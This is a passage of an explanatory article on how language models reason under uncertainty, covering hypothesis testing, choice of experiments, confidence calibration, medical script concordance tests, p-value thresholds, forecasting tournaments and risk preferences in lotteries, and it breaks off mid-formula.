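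Models trained on the output they had produced with the instruction did about as well as they had with the instruction itself. Qwen3-8B improved most when its teacher was the larger Qwen3-32B, almost tripling its success rate.

The habit partly transferred to the blicket test, which psychologists devised to study causal reasoning in children. The model places objects on a machine and has to work out which ones turn it on and in what combination. The trained models did better than untrained ones, but not as well as untrained models given a version of the instruction written for this test. That instruction alone raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86%.

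The researchers also gave the trained models competition mathematics problems and told them to try again after each wrong answer, up to five times. Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, a US school competition, up from 33% before training. On a harder set, it improved from 30% to 40%. The gains for Qwen3-32B were small and not statistically significant.

The mathematics results are weak evidence that the models had learned to look for counterexamples, because the researchers told them when an answer was wrong. The training could also have helped in other ways, such as by teaching the models to reason for longer. Testing a model trained on games without the instruction would have helped separate these effects.

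### Newer models test outside their guesses more often

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested 12 models, some of them newer, on a word version of the game. In one game, the model sees a bat, a tarsier and a bird, and the rule is "animals". The guess "vertebrates" is too narrow, but the model can discover this only by testing a set that includes an invertebrate, such as three insects.

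GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75% of the 100 games, and only 27% of its tests fitted its current guess. Models without reasoning solved at most 41%, and 66% to 82% of their tests fitted their current guess. Reasoning was not enough in small models. GPT-5-Nano solved 12% and Qwen3.5-9B solved 21%, fewer than any model without reasoning.

These results can be reconciled with the finding that reasoning does not produce more non-fitting tests, because the studies made different comparisons. Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, which isolates its effect, whereas Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that also differ in size, age and training. The most likely explanation is that some newer reasoning models have learned to test examples that do not fit their guesses, but that reasoning alone does not create this habit. The word game also always starts with examples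 that suggest too narrow a guess, which would give an advantage to a model that always ran non-fitting tests. A high score therefore does not show that a model can judge which kind of test a situation needs.

### Choosing laboratory experiments

Real experiments cost money, and their results are more informative than a yes or no. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 chose experiments from seven datasets of known results. In one dataset, the task was to find the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of ingredients, concentration and temperature. The models chose five experiments at a time, received the results, and stopped after 50 experiments.

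Statistical methods for this task predict a result *μ* for every candidate, with an uncertainty *σ*. One standard rule is to choose the candidate with the highest *μ* + 2*σ*. Suppose a familiar mixture has a predicted yield of 70% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted yield of 60% with an uncertainty of 10 points. Their scores are 74 and 80, so the rule selects the unfamiliar mixture, which could turn out much better than predicted. A greedy method uses only the predicted yield, so it selects the familiar one.

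To find out how the LLMs made this trade-off, the researchers fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing candidate *x* is proportional to

exp(*V* × *μ*(*x*) + *U* × *σ*(*x*)).

A large *V* means the model favors candidates with good predicted results, and a large *U* means it favors uncertain ones. Even with reasoning, the LLMs avoided uncertain candidates more than every statistical method that uses predictions did, including the greedy one. They also mostly proposed combinations similar to those already tested.

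Yet the models mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. They usually tried the ingredients they had called exploratory, but how strongly they said they intended to explore had little or no relation to how much they actually explored. For instance, a model can try a new ingredient but keep everything else close to an earlier experiment.

Adding a sentence that told the models to consider uncertainty changed nothing. A tool that supplied a statistical method's predictions and uncertainties moved their choices about halfway towards those of the methods that seek uncertainty. The researchers then removed the list of earlier results from the prompt for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these models could learn from the results only through the tool. This increased exploration further, which suggests that seeing the earlier experiments had kept the models' choices close to those experiments.

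The models' over-reaction to new data, mentioned earlier, rules out entrenched beliefs about chemistry as the general reason they stayed in familiar territory. The over-reaction was strongest after the first batch of results, and the models' Martingale Scores stayed negative after a correction for measurement noise. Such noise can make even a perfectly rational agent seem to over-react, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one. In at least one apparent exception, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal in a catalyst) in one dataset, with or without the tool.

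More exploration did not reliably improve results. Neither the tool nor removing earlier results clearly improved the scores, perhaps because staying close to a good result works well on some of the problems. On average, no set-up matched the best statistical method, though the LLMs beat it on two of the seven datasets.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and human experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen them in training. A published example task, which was not one of the eight, is to choose web pages in nine languages for training a small language model.

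The model or expert described each experiment and interpreted the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that trains AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

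If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because the multipliers differed greatly between tasks. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the biochemical study compared LLMs with statistical methods, and a model that does worse than such a method might still do better than a chemist. Claude Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in that study. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.84. Current models may also do better on the laboratory tasks.

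The tasks also reward different things. In the 2-4-6 game, a player whose guess is too narrow learns nothing from testing a triple that fits it. In TasteVal, every successful experiment returns a precise score, so a model that tries only ideas it expects to work still learns how well each one works. Combining and adjusting known methods was also enough to do well. An LLM classified 540 final submissions from 18 models, as well as the experts' submissions, and found none with a component new to the research literature.

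Claude Opus 5.0 seems to perform better when it has a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The lower figure also understates the model's ability relative to experts, because the experts had seen their scores.

The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best experts measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This mistake does little harm when scores are precise, as they are in TasteVal, but it could be serious in a laboratory where measurements vary more.

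Agents do worse on research problems without a simple score. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), every submission was incomplete or fell short of the standard set by scientists, and agents sometimes accepted their results despite contradictory evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers altered data so that it supported a different answer. The agents followed the altered data in only 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. An agent gains little from choosing good experiments if it ignores the results.

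### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for such failures in the working records of agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered a result but did not use it. The agent revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of the records, but the other 74% may include runs in which nothing refuted the agent's beliefs.

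*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) proposes a remedy called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register, with a probability, a reason for it and a prediction to test. To change the probability, it must attach a piece of evidence and, if the evidence comes from a calculation or analysis, certify that the result is trustworthy. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 80% or above, and refuted only at 20% or below.

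In one entry, the agent lowered its probability for a hypothesis from 35% to 16% after seeing a piece of evidence. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so the agent gave the evidence a likelihood ratio of about 0.35. A reader can look up the evidence and judge whether it deserved that much weight.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent on a question about crystal structures, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because only the protocol required the agent to state and update probabilities. They did not measure whether the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

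The register does not ensure that the agent chooses tests that could prove its hypotheses wrong. Across three research questions, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested them severely enough. They suggest having a second, independent agent review the evidence, which the first agent currently certifies itself. The reviewer could also check whether any of the tests could have counted against the hypothesis.

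## Judging how likely something is

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol makes an agent give each hypothesis a probability, but a reader can rely on these numbers only if they are calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things turn out to be true. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it puts at 80% are true. To check this, testers group many answers by stated probability and count the correct ones. Suppose 400 answers give these results:

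| Stated probability | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| 95% | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The model is calibrated at 60% confidence and overconfident at 80% and 95%. A user who trusted the 95% figure would expect 10 errors in the 200 answers given at that confidence, but the model made 40.

The Brier score sums up the quality of such probabilities in one number. It is the average of

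(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. In the last row, each correct answer scores (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, and each wrong answer scores 0.95², or 0.9025. The average over 160 correct and 40 wrong answers is 0.183. If the model had said 80% every time, it would have scored 0.160, and no other fixed number would have done better. A model therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually considers right.

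The Brier score also depends on how often a model is right, so a better score does not always mean better calibration. A model that guesses at yes-or-no questions and always gives 50% confidence scores 0.25, while one that is always right and always certain scores 0, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

### Getting a probability from a model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer and may partly reflect writing habits. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from models without reasoning were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models.

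Testers can also look at token probabilities. Before an LLM writes each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 when answering a yes-or-no question, a tester can read this as the model's estimate that "yes" is 70% likely to be correct. Many commercial services do not reveal these probabilities. The probabilities are also less informative for a reasoning model, which has usually chosen its answer before it writes the final word.

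A third way is to ask the same question many times in separate conversations and count how often the answers agree. If a model diagnoses pneumonia in seven of ten runs, its implied probability is 70%. This takes ten runs instead of one, and it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash in 20 out of 20 runs, so this method would have given its wrong answer a probability of 100%.

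Models may have better information about their own accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was right, but this signal was almost unrelated to the one that carried their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. Some overconfidence therefore seems to arise when a model puts its confidence into words.

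### Overconfidence in stated answers

For their test *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some were calculations or spatial puzzles. Others asked for an exact word from a famous book, or for a fact that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. For each question, the models gave an answer and the probability that it was correct. Someone who picks one of the four options at random and says 25% each time scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875, on average.

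| Respondent | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial puzzles and the book questions. The best models were underconfident on the questions about unknowable facts, where they gave a probability of 25% but were right more often. The human figure comes from one person, who had internet access and a minute per question, so we can infer little from it about people in general.

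*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports that overconfidence tends to be greater on harder questions. On questions for which the researchers knew the actual probability of being right, the average correlation between that probability and stated confidence was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. But a high correlation does not rule out overconfidence, because a model whose stated confidence was always 15 points too high would still have a correlation of 1.

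Some newer models are still badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) tested models that answer questions as agents. GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Models can also remove uncertainty that someone else has expressed. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested how well three LLMs preserve phrases such as "possible pneumonia" when they summarise or revise clinical documents. The models often kept fewer than half of the original expressions of uncertainty. A new wording can be harmless, as when "probable" replaces "likely", but the models also had trouble distinguishing neighbouring levels of certainty. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" where a colleague wrote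 "possible pneumonia" may skip a test that the patient needs.

### Script concordance tests

Doctors often express uncertainty without using percentages. Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how well doctors handle it. Each question describes a case, proposes a hypothesis, adds a new finding and asks how much more or less likely the finding makes the hypothesis. The usual scale runs from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

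Suppose a woman has chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight, and the hypothesis is a blood clot in her lungs. The new finding is that one of her calves is swollen. Six of ten experts choose +2, three choose +1 and one chooses 0. In the usual scoring method, the most popular rating earns one point, and each other rating earns its number of votes divided by the top rating's votes, so +2 earns 1, +1 earns 0.5 and 0 earns 0.17. If the new finding were instead that she had her tonsils out as a child, most experts would presumably choose 0.

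McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten sets used in different countries and specialties, and published their results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They compared LLMs with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The table combines scores from the final study, as given in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, with two from the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*

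| Model | Score | Version of the study |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% | Final |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% | Final |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% | Preprint |
| o1-preview | 58.2% | Final |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% | Final |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% | Preprint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% | Final |

The models matched or beat the students on several exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They chose the ends of the rating scale too often, and they judged a hypothesis more or less likely even when the new finding was irrelevant. Models' difficulty listing alternative diagnoses, which Mass General Brigham reported, cannot explain these errors, because a script concordance test supplies the hypothesis.

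The reactions to irrelevant findings are better evidence of a bias than the extreme ratings, because a rating of 0 has only one meaning, while "much more likely" is vague. A model that uses that phrase more freely than doctors do would lose points even if its probability estimate were the same as theirs. The score also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about how informative a finding is.

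The PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step might make them less flexible in uncertain cases. The scores only partly support this. GPT-4o, a conversational model, beat three of the reasoning models, but the best model, o3, is a reasoning model. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### Dichotomania

Scientists often report the strength of a result as a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, they call a result "statistically significant" if its *p*-value is below 0.05. Results with *p*-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are almost equally strong evidence, but many researchers conclude that there is an effect in the first case and none in the second, an error critics call dichotomania.

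McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, looked for it in 12 models from 2024 or earlier. They used three questions on which researchers had made the error in previous studies:

| Task | Study described to the model | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Cancer patients who wrote about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average, and those who wrote about others' misfortunes lived 7.5 | Which group lived longer on average? | The first group |
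| Prediction | 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B | On which drug is a new patient more likely to recover? | Drug A |
| Decision | The same drug study | Which drug would you advise? | Drug A |

Each model answered every version 100 times, with *p*-values from 0.01 to 0.27. The *p*-value does not affect the answer to the description task, because 8.2 is greater than 7.5 regardless. With no other information, the probability that drug A is better is 1 − *p*/2. This is 97.55% at a *p*-value of 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. Even at 0.26, the highest value in the drug tasks, it is 87%.

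On the prediction task, every model except Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest and oldest Claude model in the study, chose drug A much less often once the *p*-value rose above 0.05. GPT-4o wrote in one run that 0.049 was significant evidence of a difference, and in another that 0.051 was not enough. On the decision task, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku did well, but several others, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, still switched answers at 0.05.

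Most versions of ChatGPT did well on the description task when every option began by limiting the question to the people in the study. Many models did worse without this reminder. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the statement that the groups' averages did not differ in 770 of 3,000 trials, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so in 1,566, even though the prompt contained both averages.

Warnings did not help. McShane and colleagues gave the models advice from the American Statistical Association, including the principle that no decision should rest only on whether a *p*-value passes a threshold. With this advice, even Claude 3 Haiku started to switch at 0.05 on the prediction task. McShane and colleagues suspect that mentioning thresholds made the models give them more weight. They also tested o3-mini, an early reasoning model, and it switched at 0.05 on both drug questions.

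Every decision rule has a threshold at which the advice changes, and the right threshold depends on how bad each of the two errors is. A *p*-value of 0.05 corresponds to a 97.5% probability that drug A is better. By the formula *F* / (*F* + *M*), this is the right threshold only if wrongly recommending A is 39 times as bad as wrongly passing it over, and nothing in the question suggests that it is. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and A is the right choice at every *p*-value tested.

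The instructions asked the conversational models for only the letter of an option, which left them no room to reason. McShane and colleagues doubt that larger models of the same kind will interpret statistics better. Their results partly support this, since newer models did not consistently beat older ones. However, LLM-based systems have since improved greatly at another task that depends on probabilities.

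### Forecasting tournaments

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The news agency AFP reported that no AI had won it before. The best AI system had come eighth a year earlier, when Ben Wilson, who compares human and AI forecasters at Metaculus, warned that the contest had only 60 questions and that most contestants were amateurs (news story reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours, *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes*, 2025). Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by August 2026 he thought AI agents were close, though he now also works with an AI forecasting company.

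A more demanding comparison pits the ten best bots from a Metaculus tournament against ten professional forecasters chosen for their record. Each side combines its members' forecasts into one. If an event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 66%, and it happens, the bots score −9.5. If it does not happen, the formula uses the probabilities they gave to it not happening. The table shows the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts these scores into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the actual outcome than the professionals did.

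| Tournament | Bots' average score | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 18% less |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% less |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less |

The latest gap is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the two sides are equal, and reading it that way would be dichotomania again. The spring result, for example, was compatible with anything from a 5% disadvantage to a 2% advantage for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

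ForecastBench, a separate test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar picture. Harford (October 2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports these scores on its accuracy index:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with exceptional records) | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| LLMs without special tuning | just over 61 |
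| Always saying 50% | 50 |

Harford's examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097 and 61 to about 0.152. But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 on different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adjusts for difficulty and warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute also notes that LLMs may have an advantage on questions from data series, because these questions reward looking up large amounts of data. In July 2026, however, a system from the company Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, many of which require judgment about one-off events.

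### Why forecasting systems do better than chat answers

The gap between 61 and 68.8 on ForecastBench suggests that much of the forecasting skill comes from what developers build around a model. A typical bot run by Metaculus searches the news, makes five forecasts with the same prompt and submits a combination of them. The prompt instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, one way the event could fail to happen and one way it could happen. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. These instructions give the model a prior and make it consider both outcomes before it gives a probability.

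Combining forecasts removes some random errors. Suppose five runs give 20%, 25%, 25%, 30% and 80%, and the 80% came from the model fixating on one dramatic news story. The median is 25%, and the stray forecast does not change it. The median cannot correct an error that all five runs share. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Differences this small could be due to chance. Adding weaker bots made the result worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

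More reasoning also helped. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the setting made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256 for independent comparisons, but these were not fully independent because all the models answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 improved from 4.6 points per question to 11.3.

The evidence that search improves forecasts is surprisingly weak. Eleven bots used DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, including one with no search. The bot that used AskNews, a widely used news service, beat the one without search, but their margins of error overlapped. Search must matter for questions about events after a model's training data ends, so DeepSeek-R1 may have made poor use of what it found. In a survey after the spring tournament, some bot makers said research quality was a bottleneck.

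Explicit scoring probably matters as well. Developers can see how each forecast turned out and change the system, and Metaculus recommended in 2025 that they review their bots' reasoning on past questions. The scoring rules also penalize false certainty heavily. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a wrong forecast gets 0.98 at 99% confidence but only 0.49 at 70%. A person who asks a chatbot whether a lump is dangerous typically gets one answer, with no record of how similar answers turned out.

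The tournaments also select for good systems. In the spring, Metaculus chose its ten bots from 173, using separate questions so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the choice. The bots' results therefore show what carefully built systems can do, and an ordinary chat answer may be much worse. This difference may be shrinking, since *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

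Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a decision usually depends on what would happen under each option. A patient considering surgery, for example, wants to know the chance of recovery with and without it. Alexander lists making such conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still need to test. These forecasts are harder to score because nobody learns what would have happened under the option the patient did not choose.

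## Choosing between risky options

Economists study choices with known probabilities using lotteries, which are options defined by their possible payoffs and the probability of each. A lottery with a 70% chance of $100 and a 30% chance of nothing has an expected, or average, payoff of 0.7 × $100, or $70. Someone who cares only about the expected payoff would choose this lottery over a certain $60.

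A risk-averse person may sensibly take the $60. Suppose the utility of money to this person is the square root of the amount, so that $100 has a utility of 10. The lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 10, or 7, which is also the utility of a certain $49. The lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the person considers as good as the lottery, is therefore $49. A certainty equivalent below the expected payoff indicates risk aversion, and one equal to it indicates risk neutrality.

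Risk aversion is not in itself an error, but some combinations of choices are. Most people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, yet prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that $4,000 has more than 1.25 times the utility of $3,000, and the second implies that it has less, so no utility function allows both. Psychologists call this pattern the certainty effect.

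Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually make such choices. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and each extra dollar matters less as the gain or loss grows. People also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion) and give small probabilities too much weight.

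In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, people imagined receiving $1,000 and then chose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. Most took the certain $500. In a second problem, people imagined receiving $2,000 and then chose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Most gambled. The final amounts are the same in both problems: a certain $1,500, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Prospect theory explains the switch. If the impact of a gain or loss grows with its 0.88th power, as they later estimated, a 50% chance of $1,000 has only 0.92 times the impact of a certain $500, so the gamble is less attractive than the sure gain but also less painful than the sure loss.

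People also choose differently depending on how they learn the odds. They tend to give rare events too much weight when someone describes the odds, and too little when they have only seen past outcomes. One reason for the underweighting is that a short record often contains no rare events. A payoff with a 5% chance is missing from 36% of samples of 20 outcomes. Users may give an LLM either kind of information, such as a supplier's failure rate or a list of past deliveries.

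### Reasoning models and people on the same lotteries

Ge and colleagues asked 20 LLMs and 360 people in the United States to choose between the lotteries in each of three pairs. They described the lotteries either by stating the odds or by listing 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser that always maximises the expected payoff. For the leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5.

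For people it was only 0.14, though Ge and colleagues had picked lotteries on which people tend not to choose the option with the highest average payoff. The conversational models' choices did not closely resemble people's either. Claude Haiku 4.5's were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.42.

When shown past payoffs instead of stated odds, all the leading models chose less like the payoff maximiser and more like the humans. The shift was moderate for the reasoning models and very large for the conversational ones. To describe this shift, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory with a decisiveness parameter, which measures how reliably a chooser picks the option with the higher value under the fitted theory. The parameter could range from 0.01 (almost random) to 1,000 (almost no randomness).

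| Chooser | Gains, stated odds | Gains, past payoffs | Losses, stated odds | Losses, past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1,000 | 460 | 802 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 832 | 1,000 | 711 | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 815 | 147 | 857 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 221 | 4.8 | 244 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 181 | 11 | 149 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 2.6 | 42 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 39 |
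| People | 96 | 7 | 0.01 | 7 |

The individual values are imprecise, and the theory poorly fits the conversational models' choices from past payoffs. It is clearer that these models became far more erratic without stated odds. Some of their departures may be reasonable, because a short record can favour the worse lottery by chance. Many models did choose better with 100 past payoffs than with 20, which also suggests that the list's length was not the problem.

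### Option order, framing and explanations

Reasoning models almost always made the same choice when Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the lotteries, but the order strongly influenced conversational models. Asking for a one-sentence justification moved most models closer to the payoff maximiser, while asking for a mathematical one often moved them part of the way back. Either request moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from the maximiser, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may write more when asked for a mathematical justification, but not reason better.

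More surprisingly, conversational models appeared more sensitive than people to whether the amounts were gains or losses. The measure was

frame consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|,

where *p*(gain) and *p*(loss) are how often the chooser picks a particular lottery when the amounts are gains and when they are losses. A payoff maximiser scores 1, because the lottery with the higher average gain becomes the one with the higher average loss. But people who follow prospect theory, and so pick the safer lottery for gains and the riskier one for losses, also score 1. So does someone who picks at random. A person who is risk averse throughout and always picks the safer lottery scores 0. The high human score is therefore weak evidence that framing had little effect on people.

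Mathematical training was also linked to better choices in other model families. With stated odds, Qwen3-30B-Instruct chose almost at random on losses (a decisiveness of 0.01), while the thinking version of the same model reached 1,000. Larger models also tended to match both the payoff maximiser and human choices more closely than smaller ones did.

### Newer models mostly maximise the average

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models chose a gamble over a sure option, both when the gamble had the higher expected payoff and when the sure option did.

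| Model | Accepted when the gamble was better on average | When the two were equal | When the gamble was worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 14% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 28% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 26% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 38% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 32% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 57% | 54% |

Every model except GPT-4o-mini usually chose the option with the better average outcome. When the two options were equal on average, these models tended to decline the gamble, which does not worsen the average outcome. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model, accepted more than half of the gambles that were worse on average.

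*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) measured models' certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they value as much as a gamble. In the basic test, a model chooses between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (units in a game) and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at about 10, which gives a measured certainty equivalent of roughly 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 was clearly risk averse at 7.57, GPT-5.1 was nearly risk neutral at 9.29, and GPT-5.6 was risk neutral at 9.49.

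Most of the newest models were also very stable. Reversing the order of the options did not change the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 0.95 tokens when the order was reversed, and by 1.46 tokens when all the sure amounts were offered together instead of separately. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that stability and risk neutrality increased together because newer models more often calculate the expected payoff, and a calculation gives the same answer regardless of the question's wording. Consistent with this, older models came closer to risk neutrality when they could write out their reasoning.

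Maximising the average is not always good advice, since many users have good reason to avoid risk. Some models were more risk-averse when the tokens were for a person instead of the model itself. The certainty equivalent fell from 9.10 to 7.98 for Claude Opus 5 and from 9.60 to 7.76 for Kimi K3, but stayed at 9.50 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models also became more risk averse as the stakes grew. Each gamble offered an even chance of half or one and a half times an average payoff, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. At $10, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average for certainty. At $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol would give up about 8% and Claude Opus 5 about 15%. Claude Opus 5 would therefore accept a certain payment of about $8.5 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Many people would accept much less. Tests with small sums will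 not show how such a model would treat someone's retirement savings.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-14B. Their models had to answer with a single token, which left no room to calculate. The task was also to pick an investment portfolio, a setting where caution is customary. Each option had an expected return *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* (a measure of how much the return varies), both in per cent. They modelled the value of a portfolio to an LLM as

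*μ* − *β* × (*σ*² + *μ*²),

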